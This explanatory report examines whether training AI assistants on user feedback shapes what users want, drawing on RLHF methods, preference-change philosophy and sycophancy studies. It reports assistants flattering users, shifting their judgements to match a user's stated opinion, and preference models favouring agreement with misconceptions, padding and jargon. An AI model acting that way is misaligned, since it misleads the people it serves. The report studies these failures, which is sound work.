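# Whether Training AI Assistants on User Feedback Teaches People to Want Cheaper Answers

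## How user feedback trains an assistant, and the argument in four premises

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are built on large language models, which are programs that generate text. Their developers train these models further to hold a conversation and carry out requests, and much of that training relies on human approval. People compare answers, click a thumbs-up, pick one of two drafts or come back the next day, and developers adjust the model to produce more of what people approved of. Feedback-based training here means any adjustment of a model towards what people rate highly, choose or return to.

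One familiar worry about training on user feedback is that it makes assistants flatter their users. Another is that people who get quick, agreeable answers every day might gradually stop wanting slower, less comfortable ones. Both worries depend on details of how the training works.

### From a text predictor to an assistant

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large amount of writing, most of it from the web. At this stage, the model continues text and has no particular tendency to answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example in which Llama 3.1 405B Base, a pretrained model, received the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the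 calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

The classic method for those later stages comes from OpenAI. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors. The contractors first wrote example answers for the model to imitate, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. They then ranked four to nine of the model's own answers to each prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs in which one answer is preferred to the other.

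Such a comparison records how a trained contractor who does not know the user judges a piece of text. Ouyang and colleagues concede that the contractors, who had not written most of the prompts, may have misread what the users wanted. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Early on, the team also asked them to mark potentially harmful answers, but stopped because this required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text.

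An answer can also win a comparison without being right. Lambert points out that every answer on offer may be wrong, in which case the rater picks the least bad one. Another textbook, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), adds that a rater may favour a longer answer because it looks more helpful, or a confident answer that is false.

### The preference model

Forty people cannot rate every answer a model tries out during training, so the developer trains a second model to stand in for them. This preference model (the technical literature mostly says "reward model") takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score. The usual way to connect scores with human choices is the Bradley–Terry formula, which gives the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B:

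$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Suppose A scores 2 and B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or about 0.73, which means roughly 73 out of 100 raters should pick A. A difference of 2 would give 0.88, and equal scores give 0.5. Scores of 102 and 101 give 0.73 again, since only the difference counts. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other answers' scores, and no particular score means "good".

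The developer trains the preference model on the recorded comparisons, penalising it by $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave to the rater's actual choice. In the example above, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose A and 1.31 if the rater chose B. Over tens of thousands of comparisons, the model learns to give high scores to features that tend to go with winning, which may include accuracy and a confident tone. The formula does not distinguish features that make an answer good from features that make it look good.

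The formula also idealises people. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists two assumptions behind it: that only score differences matter, and that preferences are transitive, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Both fail in practice. Another simplification matters more for this report. A preference model gives each answer a fixed score based on what some people chose at one time, but human preferences, as Lambert notes, drift with experience, possibly even during a long labelling session.

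### Training against the score

In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the assistant receives a prompt and writes an answer, the preference model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. In symbols, the developer looks for the policy $\pi$ (the assistant's way of mapping prompts to answers) that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

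The first term is the average score of answers $y$ to prompts $x$. The second measures how far the assistant has moved from its starting point $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Developers include the penalty because the score is only a proxy for usefulness, and training that optimizes the score hard enough produces text that scores well but helps nobody.

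In the standard set-up, each round consists of one prompt, one answer and then a reward. The reward comes before any user has acted on the answer, and often there is no user, only a prompt from a dataset.

According to Lambert, developers now combine this recipe with reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, and use other AI models for some of the judging that human raters used to do. The balance between human and AI judgements in training the latest models is not public. Any argument that human approval shapes how today's assistants behave has to account for these other influences.

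### What real users add

"User feedback" here means signals such as a thumbs up or down, whether the user continues the conversation, the sentiment of their next message, and whether they return the next day. It excludes the judgements of paid raters. Raters follow guidelines and users do not, which some developers see as a reason to learn from users directly. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Meta, lists the signals above as possibilities and argues that annotators' judgements are a poor proxy for the goals of the people who use a chatbot.

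Han and colleagues trained a model to predict the probability that an answer would receive a Love reaction, a heart that users of the Meta AI chatbot can attach to a message. They used that prediction as a score in reinforcement learning, alongside separate scores for helpfulness and safety based on annotators' judgements. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. Every other answer counts as a zero in the training data, whether the user hated it or found it useful but didn't mark it. The team says the resulting score is poor at distinguishing factual answers from non-factual ones.

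Thumbs ratings are also sparse. Users left them on about 0.6% of turns in a chat tool for software developers described in *Reading Between the Lines* (2025). Users' follow-up messages are far more plentiful but harder to interpret. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) gives the example of a user who praised an answer and, in the same message, asked the assistant to continue from step 17, which combined approval with a complaint that the answer had stopped short.

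| Signal | What it records | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Paid rater's comparison | Which answer a trained stranger prefers on reading | What the person who asked had in mind |
| Thumb or emoji reaction | One user's pleasure or annoyance | The great majority who never click, and the reason for the click |
| User's choice between two drafts | Which draft the user likes better | Whether either draft was any good |
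| User's next message | Thanks, correction, complaint, a repeated question | Everyone who leaves without another word |
| Time spent, messages sent, return visits | That use continued | Why it continued: usefulness, habit, company, lack of an alternative |

Nothing in the table records whether the answer proved good later, and this is the largest omission. Suppose a woman asks an assistant whether her plan for a café will work. The assistant calls the plan strong and suggests a loyalty card, and she clicks the thumbs-up. That rating is still in the log eighteen months later, when the café closes because the rent was too high for the street. The assistant would have checked the rent if it had put more work into its answer.

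The size of the gap varies. A programmer who runs the suggested code and types "still broken" has reported an outcome within a minute. People harmed by bad advice may stop using the product, so return visits partly reflect consequences, along with everything else that brings people back. The signals are weakest where consequences come slowly and nobody connects them with the answer.

### Versions that compete on use

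User feedback can shape an assistant even when it isn't part of the reward. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company updates ChatGPT. It trains a candidate model, runs various checks, and then gives the model to a small number of users in an A/B test, comparing thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. In a similar test at Meta, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions of the assistant, each of which answered at least a million prompts, and counted the heart reactions.

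A developer who tests many versions and keeps the ones people use more will end up with an assistant that suits heavy use, even if thumbs-up ratings and return visits were never used as training rewards. This selection is coarser than training, but it pushes the assistant in the same direction. Effects that appear only after a test ends can't count against a version. In its first statement on a GPT-4o update that it withdrew in April 2025, OpenAI conceded that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (reproduced in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 2025).

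Engagement optimisation means choosing or training a system to increase use, whether in time spent, messages sent or return visits. It is older than chatbots. Han and colleagues trace their method to recommender systems, which learn from clicks, views and likes. They picked the Love reaction partly because it correlated with retention, meaning that a user was still active 8 to 14 days after first using the product.

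Sycophancy, by contrast, is a trait of the answers. A sycophantic answer agrees with, affirms or flatters the user more than the facts or the user's interests warrant. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) defines sycophancy more broadly as a model's seeking human approval in unwanted ways, a usage it takes from earlier work by Cotra and by Perez and colleagues. Sycophancy can arise without any effort to increase use, because paid raters who have never used the product can reward flattery. A company can also increase use without sycophancy by making its assistant faster and more accurate.

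### The argument

A cheap-to-provide answer is one that takes the assistant or its provider less work, money or risk than an answer that would serve the user's original request. Praise for the café plan is cheap in this sense, and a check of local rents is not. With that notion in hand, the argument that feedback-based training teaches people to want cheaper answers has four premises:

1. People often reward features of an answer that are cheap to supply.
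2. Training on their feedback makes assistants supply more of those features.
3. Living with such assistants changes what people want.
4. The changed wants feed back into training.

To show that people reward features that take little work to produce, a researcher needs pairs of answers that differ in one such feature but are otherwise equally good, and a measure of quality separate from user approval. Without that measure, the researcher can't distinguish a preference for agreement from a preference for good answers, because good answers often agree with a sensible user. The researcher also needs to assess how much work each feature takes, since intuition is misleading here. A long answer takes more computation than a short one, but padding an answer still takes much less work than checking the rents. Even if people do reward these features, assistants may be unaffected if developers give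 enough weight to other things. OpenAI's list of what its reward signals take into account includes correctness and safety as well as whether users like the answers.

To test the claim about training, researchers should train the same model with and without the feedback signal, hold everything else fixed, and compare the answers. Comparing a product before and after an update gives weaker evidence, since an update usually includes several changes. Even if the experiment shows that the signal makes the assistant more sycophantic, its users may not have changed. They might discount the praise, find it grating, or move to a competitor.

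The most convincing test of whether assistants change what people want would randomly assign people to assistants that differ in the trait at issue, and measure their preferences before and after use, and again once the assistant is gone. It should look for a preference shift, a lasting change in how a person ranks options. The café owner who takes the quick answer because nothing else is on offer has not undergone one. The comparison group matters as much as the outcome. Any assistant is fast and always available, however its developer trained it, so a study that compares people who have an assistant with people who have none may find a real change without showing that feedback-based training caused it. A study of that training has to compare people whose assistants were trained differently.

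The claim that users' changed wants feed back into training needs evidence from successive rounds of training. That evidence would have to show that people whose wants have shifted give different feedback from people whose wants have not, that this feedback reaches the training data or the A/B tests, and that the next model differs because of it. Lambert warns that developers may adopt implicit measures, such as how long a page stays open, without examining how those measures interact with later training and deployment. But users' wants could change without affecting training, for instance if the developer relied on paid raters whose own tastes had not changed. The damage would then be a single shift in what users want, which training would not deepen. If the changed wants do affect training, each new assistant learns from tastes that earlier assistants helped to form.

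## What it is for a preference to change

After a year of using an assistant every day, people may ask shorter questions, check fewer answers or see less of their friends. These changes don't show whether people want different things, because behaviour can change for many reasons while a person's wants stay the same.

For a lasting change in someone's ranking of options to count as a preference shift, it has to go beyond any change in what is available or in what she knows. Write $x \succ_1 y$ for "she prefers x to y at time 1". In the clearest case of a preference shift,

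$$x \succ_1 y \quad \text{but} \quad y \succ_2 x,$$

although x and y cost her the same as before and she believes the same things about them. Suppose x is an answer with sources that takes a minute, and y is an instant answer without any. In January she picks x. In December she picks y, although x still takes a minute and she has learned nothing new about what sources are good for. Her preference has shifted. If x had come to take an hour, her switch to y would be no evidence of a shift.

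There is no natural cutoff for how long a change must persist to count as "lasting", so a researcher has to choose one. At a minimum, the new ranking should persist after the circumstances that produced it have ended.

### What people choose and what they say

Observers infer a revealed preference from a person's choices, whereas a stated preference is one the person reports. Most of the signals that developers collect are of the revealed kind. They share a weakness because people's choices depend on their expectations as well as their tastes, as Rosenberg notes in *Prospects for the Elimination of Tastes from Economics and Ethics* (online 2009). The same click on an instant answer could come from someone who cares little for sources, or from someone who cares a great deal but wrongly expects the instant answer to be just as reliable.

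Asking her would help, but people misreport their reasons, sometimes because they don't know them. In *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, Colburn (2011) borrows an example from Roger Crisp about a brand of cosmetics. The buyer says she wants to look good, but she actually buys the brand because advertising has linked it to her unconscious desire for adventure.

### Five changes that resemble a shift

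**Learning.** A farm labourer who is reluctant to move to the city may prefer it once he lives there. In *Sour grapes – utilitarianism and the genesis of wants*, the social theorist Elster (1982) asks whether such a man has learned what city life is like or has merely got used to it, and suggests sending him back to the farm to find out. He should still prefer the city if he learned something, but should come to prefer the farm again if he simply adjusts to wherever he lives. Elster admits that the test can mislead, since some addictions are also irreversible and further learning can also reverse a preference. He counts both learning and habituation as changes of preference. The definition above excludes learning, because the labourer's beliefs about the city have changed.

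A user who stops requesting long reports after the reports move to a more expensive subscription may want them as much as ever. The same is true if the reports become less available, or if requesting them starts to involve more waiting, effort or embarrassment.

**Habit.** Deciding takes time and attention, so it is often sensible to repeat the last decision. The economists Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, work out how often a shopper should look around for a better price. Let $C$ be the cost of a search, $p$ the best price that a search turns up, and $\delta$ the fraction by which the price creeps up with each purchase until she searches again. She spends least if she searches once every

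$$r = \sqrt{\frac{2C}{\delta p}}$$

purchases. If a search costs $2, the price is $4 and the creep is 1%, $r$ is 10. She therefore buys nine times out of ten without looking around, and this loyalty involves no fondness for the seller. A user who no longer compares the assistant's answers with anything else may be doing the same. If she sees two answers side by side and picks the one from elsewhere, only habit was keeping her.

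People may avoid long reports because they have lost skill at reading them. Someone who hasn't read one for a year may need forty minutes for a report that used to take her twenty, so she avoids them. If a few weeks of practice bring her back to reports, her preference between a report and a summary that took equal effort may never have changed.

**A different standard of comparison.** Elster cites a finding from *The American Soldier*, a 1949 study of the US military, that people were more frustrated with the promotion system in the services with better chances of promotion. Robert Merton attributed this to frequent promotion raising hopes too far. Users' ratings of assistants could shift in the same way. After months of excellent answers, a user may give six out of ten to an answer she would once have given eight, and still prefer it to every alternative. After months of poor answers, she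 may give a mediocre one an eight. In both cases her scores have changed, but she may still rank the answers in the same order.

### Stable tastes and changing costs

Some economists doubt that any changes in preference remain once these look-alikes are excluded. Stigler and Becker assume that people ultimately want things they produce for themselves, such as the enjoyment of music, using time, skill and the goods they buy. They also assume that experience and information change how much time or money this production takes. They argue that these changes can explain addiction, habit, fashion and the effects of advertising, and that this explanation yields more predictions than an appeal to fickle tastes. They conclude that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and similar among people.

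Music is their main example. The more good music a person hears, the more she tends to want, which looks like a growing taste. In their model, the price of a unit of musical enjoyment is

$$\pi = \frac{w}{MP} - A,$$

where $w$ is the value of an hour of her time, $MP$ is the enjoyment that an extra hour produces, and $A$ is the value of the time she will save later because listening now trains her ear. Suppose an hour is worth $20 and gives a beginner four units of enjoyment. Leaving $A$ aside, each unit costs her $5. With practice she gets eight units from an hour, and the price falls to $2.50. She "buys" more because it has become cheaper for her, while her taste for musical enjoyment is what it always was.

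Heroin works the other way round, because each use reduces the euphoria that later doses produce. Suppose a dose first yields ten units of euphoria and later only five. A user who cuts back from ten units to eight then needs 1.6 doses instead of one. If his demand for euphoria is insensitive enough to its price, he keeps taking more heroin even as he gets less euphoria.

Liking is the enjoyment of a thing when one has it, and wanting is the pull to seek it again. A heroin user seeks the drug more even as he enjoys it less. Stigler and Becker explain this with a constant taste for euphoria, which now takes more heroin to produce. On a rival explanation, the pull has grown independently of the enjoyment. The two explanations have different implications if the drug stops producing any euphoria and the user knows it. A man who takes it only for euphoria should then stop, whereas a man whose wanting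 no longer depends on his liking may carry on. The distinction matters for anyone who learns from return visits, since people can come back more often to something they enjoy less.

The usual complaint about the claim that tastes are stable is that it is true by definition. In a 2001 article for Mises Daily, Gene Callahan objects that the two economists rule out changes of taste by relabelling each one as a change in "consumption capital", their term for accumulated skill and experience. The objection is strong when nobody can measure the capital independently. Reading speed is measurable, so the claim that a user avoids reports because she has become a slower reader could turn out false. If she reads as fast as ever and still avoids them, a defender of stable tastes has to find something else that has made reports more burdensome, and can always propose another explanation of this kind.

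But the approach does make predictions. One is that a permanent change in circumstances will alter the behaviour of the young more than that of the old, because the young have longer to benefit from new skills. (The assumption that the young are more impressionable predicts the same thing, so this doesn't decide between the theories.) Stigler and Becker say that their thesis can't be proved directly, and they defend it as a way of doing economics. One can follow their advice to look for a changed cost first and still conclude, if the search fails, that someone's tastes have changed.

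### The fox and the grapes

In the fable, a hungry fox who can't reach some grapes declares that they are sour. Elster uses him against utilitarianism, the view that societies should choose whatever best satisfies people's wants. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. If satisfying wants is all that matters, the fox loses nothing by going without grapes he doesn't want.
2. He doesn't want them only because he is convinced that he can't have them.
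3. A lack of desire with that origin can't justify keeping the grapes from him.
4. So satisfying wants can't be all that matters. It also matters how people came by their wants.

Elster calls a preference adaptive when a person's limited options have shaped it without his awareness. The discomfort of wanting the unattainable drives this process. In what Elster calls character planning, by contrast, someone notices that he is frustrated and deliberately trains himself to want what he can get, as the Stoics advised. Adaptive preferences also differ from restrictions that people impose on themselves, as when a couple marry partly to make leaving harder, because in those cases the preference produced the limit.

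Adaptation must also change how the person values the option, not only what he believes about it. An employee who misses a promotion and says that his superiors fear his ability has misread the situation. If he says instead that the top job isn't worth having, he may have adapted. Elster points out that the fox in the French version of the fable is a poor example by this standard, because he falsely believes that the grapes are too green.

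Adaptation also doesn't require anyone to engineer it. Rulers benefit when their subjects are content with little, but Elster thinks the subjects adapt because frustration is hard to bear, not because of that benefit. Similarly, an assistant's provider could save money because users had stopped hoping for careful answers, even if it hadn't planned this.

Elster offers two tests. If a person wants to do something and knows that she is free not to do it, then necessity hasn't shaped her want, though some other disreputable process may have. The second test concerns reversals. When the fox gives up on grapes, he may become indifferent between fruits he used to rank, but if he preferred raspberries to strawberries, he shouldn't start preferring strawberries. In another example, a free man would rather be a prisoner in a concentration camp than a guard, and would rather be free than either. Once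 inside, he ranks being a guard above being free. Losing the option of freedom gives him no reason to reverse his earlier ranking.

Satisfaction is a poor guide to whether a change in preferences is good. Elster imagines people who were content before industrialisation, then became better off but less satisfied because their wants grew faster than their means. He thinks the change could still be good if it freed them from wants that poverty had shaped, even though their satisfaction scores would fall.

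A series of choices that each look like improvements is not a good guide either. Elster uses the economist von Weizsäcker's example of a man who always wants more of whichever good he has less of. He starts with 1/2 a unit of one good and 3/2 of another, and gladly trades this for (3/4, 1/2), then for (1/4, 3/4), then for (3/8, 1/4). Each trade gives him 50% more of the good he had less of. A record of his choices would show only approvals, but after the third trade he holds 5/8 of a unit in total, down from two.

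Elster's account is weakest on autonomy. He objects to adaptive preferences because they aren't autonomous, but says he can't give a criterion for autonomous wants. Colburn argues that this leaves him unable to explain what is wrong with adaptation or to separate it cleanly from character planning. Calling adaptation "causal" doesn't separate the two, because planning also has causes. If adaptation were wrong because it is unconscious, hunger and sleepiness would be wrong too, since they also arise without a plan. In character planning a person's higher-order wishes shape her ordinary ones, but this doesn't settle the distinction either, because a higher-order wish may itself be an adaptation. For example, a woman may wish to have only obedient desires because she has adapted to a chauvinistic society.

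Colburn's repair appeals to covert influence, which is influence that could not explain the preference if the person were aware of it. The fox can't sincerely say, "I think they are sour because I can't reach them," but someone training herself to enjoy cheaper food can state her reason without embarrassment. Bovens (1992), in *Sour grapes and character planning*, instead distinguishes the two by coherence, arguing that planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences while sour grapes does not.

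Adaptive preferences and preference shifts overlap, but they are not the same. If the fox wants the grapes again once somebody lowers the vine, his preference was adaptive but the change didn't last. A preference can also change permanently while every option remains available.

### Wants that producers create

The fox wants less than he did, and nobody set out to change him. *The Dependence Effect*, a chapter of Galbraith's *The Affluent Society* (1958), is about people who want more, partly because producers make them. Galbraith reasons that production is urgent only if the wants it satisfies are urgent, and that wants can't be urgent if production creates them. He argues that production in rich societies increasingly creates wants, through advertising and through the sight of what the neighbours have bought, so those wants can't justify more production.

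Galbraith is troubled by production that creates the wants it satisfies, and so "only fills a void that it has itself created". He doesn't say that a want must have a respectable origin. If demons filled a man every morning with a passion for silk shirts, it would make sense to find him shirts. But he might do better to have fewer demons if he had bred them himself and his efforts to satisfy them stirred them up further.

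In *The Non Sequitur of the "Dependence Effect"* (1961), Hayek grants that people acquire almost all their wants from others but denies that this tells us how much those wants matter. Nobody would long for novels if nobody had written any. He learned his own taste for Jane Austen from others, and schools deliberately teach children such tastes. If Galbraith's reasoning were sound, literature would be worth little.

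Hayek also objects to the word "creates". He argues that producers jointly shape the surroundings in which people find out what they want, but no single producer determines what a given consumer will want, because rivals and other consumers influence her as well. He concedes that if a producer could deliberately determine people's wants, Galbraith's conclusions "would have some validity".

The example of literature shows that acquired wants can be important, but it leaves open which ones are worth having. Whether producers determine people's wants depends on the particular market. Hayek thought that even if each consumer faced only one producer, the example of other people would soon offset the harm. That is less reassuring when the product is a conversation that other people don't see. Competition also protects users less if rival assistants are trained on similar feedback and so acquire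 similar faults. Still, users have colleagues, books and search engines, and it would take evidence to show that an assistant influences them more than all of these combined.

### Three users

Ada, Ben and Chloe are invented users of AI assistants. Ada expected poor advice about a dispute with her landlord, got good advice, and now consults the assistant first. Ben used to ask for sources, never got any, and has stopped asking. Chloe has spent her evenings talking to an assistant that is never busy and rarely disagrees, and she now finds her friends tiring.

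| User | Preference shift, as defined above? | Elster | Stigler and Becker | Galbraith and Hayek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | No, she has learned something | A change through learning, if it survives a spell without the assistant | No, good advice now costs her less | No new want: she wanted good advice already |
| Ben | Only if he goes on ranking sources lower once he can have them | An adaptive preference, if he now thinks sources not worth having | No, asking costs effort and brings nothing | A want has faded, which neither discusses |
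| Chloe | Yes, if the new ranking survives rest and practice with people | Possibly a change, but not an adaptive one | No, company now takes her more effort | A new want, whose origin counts against it only for Galbraith |

Even if the assistant had only sounded competent, Ada would still want good advice. She would just have a false belief about the assistant's advice, and someone could send her back to a lawyer by showing her the mistake. In Stigler and Becker's treatment of advertising, too, it makes no difference whether the consumer's belief is correct.

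How we should interpret Ben's case depends on what he would say if the assistant offered him sources. If he would take them gladly, he has only stopped making a pointless request. If he says that sources are for pedants, he resembles the fox, and Colburn's question is whether he could keep that opinion while knowing that he formed it because he never got any. If the assistant then begins to cite its sources and Ben starts reading them again within a week, his contempt was an adaptation to not having them. If he still ignores them months later, though they take him no effort to get and he knows what they are for, his preference has changed.

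Chloe's friends were available all along, so she has not adapted to a shortage of them. She may have lost some patience and practice, as Stigler and Becker would suspect, or she may still prefer her friends' company on the whole but expect more attentiveness than anyone with a job can give. If she dreads a dinner with them all day and then enjoys it as much as she ever did, she likes her friends as much as before and only her desire to see them has weakened.

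## Cheap answers and what people reward in them

"Cheap-to-provide" has no settled technical meaning. An answer can be cheap because it takes little computing and time, because it wins approval easily without the model having had to find anything out, or because it carries little risk of displeasing the person who asked. An answer that is cheap in one of these ways is often not cheap in another. For example, people tend to dislike a flat refusal, which takes almost no computing, and to like four hundred words of general advice, which take much more.

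The premise that people reward cheap features therefore means something different in each sense of "cheap". If it just means "easily approved", the premise is true by definition, so it needs a test of effort that doesn't refer to approval. One such test is whether a model could add the feature to a draft without learning anything more about the subject. A model could add headings, technical words, a confident tone or a compliment to advice about a café without knowing which street the café is on, but it couldn't add the true rent without learning more. An experiment could then find either that people reward the features a model can add this way or that they don't.

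A short answer isn't necessarily cheap. Someone who asks for 15% of 80 needs only "12", and that answer is efficient because more work would not serve her better.

A cheap answer isn't always sycophantic. For example, "It depends on many factors" takes almost no effort to produce but doesn't flatter the user. A sycophantic answer can also take a lot of work, such as when an assistant spends an hour gathering material to support a user's mistaken theory.

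### One question, three answers

Suppose a woman asks whether her plan for a café will work. The plan names a street, assumes 60 customers a day on 26 days a month, and expects to make $3 per customer after the cost of ingredients. The assistant might praise the plan in 40 words. It might write a confident 400-word list, with headings for location, marketing, staffing and cash flow, that would suit any café. Or it might look up rents on the street, find that they are about $6,000 a month, and point out that she would make 60 × 26 × $3 = $4,680. She would need 77 customers a day to pay the rent, before paying any staff.

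A model uses computing to generate all its text, including any working the user never sees. Suppose, using invented word counts, that the model writes 3,000 words of working before a 150-word critique. The critique then takes about eight times as much generation as the list and nearly eighty times as much as the praise, not counting the search for rents. A provider can reduce the computing for all three by sending the request to a smaller model, but the critique would still take the most.

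| Answer | Words generated | What the model had to find out | Risk of displeasing her | Likely rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Praise | 40 | Nothing | Low | Good on its own, poor beside a fuller answer |
| Confident list | 400 | Nothing | Low | High |
| Checked critique | 3,150, of which she sees 150 | The rent, and what it implies | High | High if she follows the sum and wants to know, otherwise low |

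The last column is guesswork. Its entries depend on how much weight people give to agreement, length, layout and truth when they judge an answer. Researchers have measured all four, but seldom in the same study.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues tested models from 2023, so their findings about particular assistants are out of date. They asked five assistants to comment on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematical problems, and sometimes added that the user liked or disliked the text. The comments shifted to match the user's opinion. For example, Claude 2 called an explanation of why the sun looks white from space "a strong scientific argument" when the user liked it, but said the same explanation had "a flawed premise" when the user disliked it.

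To see whether human judgements encouraged this, the team took 15,000 comparisons from the data that Anthropic, the developer of Claude, had collected on helpfulness. GPT-4 labelled each pair of answers on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful or agreed more with the user. The team then predicted the winner from the labels:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i \alpha_i \phi_i\Big)$$

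Here $\phi_i$ is +1 if answer A has more of feature $i$, −1 if B has more, and 0 if they have the same amount, and $\alpha_i$ is the feature's weight, estimated from the data. This is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with the difference in scores written as a weighted sum of features a reader can name. It correctly predicted 71.3% of choices in held-out data, about the same as a 52-billion-parameter preference model on the same data.

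Sharma and colleagues found that no single feature of an answer mattered much, with the strongest raising its chance of winning a comparison from 50% to about 56%. In their main analysis, agreement with the user's beliefs ranked first, followed by an authoritative tone, empathy, relevance and truthfulness. Concision ranked near the bottom. When they varied the analysis, agreement stayed near the top but did not always rank first. A six-point difference would hardly show in one comparison, but a preference model trained on many thousands of comparisons can learn it.

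Users are often right, so agreement and quality overlap in these figures. In another experiment, the team tested cases where agreeing with the user meant endorsing a falsehood. The researchers collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. For each, they prepared three answers. One agreed and argued for the misconception, one corrected the user without explanation, with words such as "that doesn't seem right to me", and one corrected the user and explained the mistake.

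The preference model used in training Claude 2 rated agreement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually rated the explained correction above agreement, but for the hardest misconceptions (those Claude 2 itself was most likely to treat as true) it rated agreement higher 45% of the time. Crowd-workers also compared the agreeing answer with the explained correction, with five people judging each pair. They mostly chose the correction, but did so less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

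The crowd-workers couldn't look anything up, which made their task harder than necessary, but they didn't hold the misconceptions themselves. Someone who learns from an answer that her own belief is false may judge that answer less favorably, and the experiment doesn't measure this.

The bare correction was true, took only a handful of words and needed the least computation, but it lost almost every time. The agreeing answer took by far the most computation, because the researchers made it persuasive by having a model write 4,096 drafts and keeping the one that a preference model scored highest. So the preference model was rewarding explanation, and where it couldn't easily tell a true explanation from a false one, the false one had a fair chance. A false explanation still counts as easy to supply here, even when it takes more computation, because the model doesn't have to be right.

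If a preference model gives agreement higher scores, choosing answers by those scores should make an assistant more sycophantic. Sharma and colleagues tested this and got mixed results. They had a model write up to 32 answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N sampling. With this method, the assistant less often adopted a wrong answer the user had suggested or repeated the user's mistake about who wrote a poem. During its reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat such mistakes and to fit its comments to the user's taste. It was already sycophantic when reinforcement learning began, so some of its sycophancy must have come from earlier training.

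The team also gave the same preference model an extra opening exchange in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to provide them. With that prompt, it picked less sycophantic answers. In a harsher test, the researchers told a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 answers to each of the hardest misconceptions, and had different judges pick among them. A perfect judge of truth picked a sycophantic answer for about 25% of the misconceptions, and Claude 2's preference model did so for about 75%. Truthful answers were therefore available for most of these misconceptions, but the preference model often did not pick them. It did reduce sycophancy compared with picking answers at random, but by much less than it could have.

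### Padding, lists and jargon

Long answers usually contain more information than short ones, and answers with technical terms often come from a model that knows the subject. To test whether anyone rewards length or jargon for its own sake, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, made pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature. They had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to add the feature, for instance by telling it to make the answer longer and change nothing else, and then rewrite the result to remove the feature. They compared these two rewrites so that both would have any side effects of machine rewriting.

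They made 100 such pairs for each of five features: length, list structure, jargon, flattery and vagueness. Most of the questions came from real users, but for flattery the team generated questions that express an opinion, such as one asking whether modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Four preference models that anyone can download also judged the pairs, as did three commercial assistants that developers often use as automatic judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet).

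| Feature added | How often people chose the altered answer | How often the preference models chose it |
|---|---|---|
| Padding | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| List structure | About as often as the models | 89.5% |
| Flattery | About half the time | Less often than people |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the models | About 61% |

People disliked the longer, padded version two times out of three and the jargon version four times out of five. Across all five features, the preference models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of cases. The correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred was +0.36 for one strong preference model and −0.12 for people, so people on balance slightly disliked the features the model rewarded.

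Even so, the models had probably learned these preferences from human choices. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the data used to train the four preference models. Annotators had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two answers was a list, and the answer with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one contained it. In ordinary data, jargon may come with expertise, so an annotator who picks the expert answer also picks the jargon. The preference model may then reward jargon even when it serves no purpose.

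This complicates the premise that people reward cheap features. An assistant may learn to pad its answers even though most people dislike padding, because the preference model trained on people's choices predicts them wrongly. Further training on examples in which the answer with the added feature loses partly corrected the models, reducing their disagreement with the human majority from 39.4% to 32.5%. Nearly all of the improvement was in jargon and vagueness.

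Lists are a different case, because people preferred them about as strongly as the models did, even though the rewriting had added no information. A list may be easier to read, in which case the preference is sensible and using one is an easy improvement. Lists become a problem when the layout hides a lack of specific content, as in the generic advice about the café.

The result for flattery is less alarming than the study's title suggests. The researchers told GPT-4o to be more agreeable without going over the top, and people preferred the flattering version about half the time. Only 85 of the 100 pairs produced a usable majority, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to 60%. The commercial assistants, by contrast, chose the flattering version in about 75–85% of cases. A developer who replaces human raters with such assistants could end up with more flattery than the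 raters would have preferred.

The evidence on vagueness is the weakest of the five, because the questions needed specialist knowledge and three of the researchers judged the pairs themselves, knowing what they were testing. All the questions were in English. Each called for a single reply, so the study can't show whether people tire of flattery or come to enjoy it over a long conversation.

### What people say they want and what they rate highly

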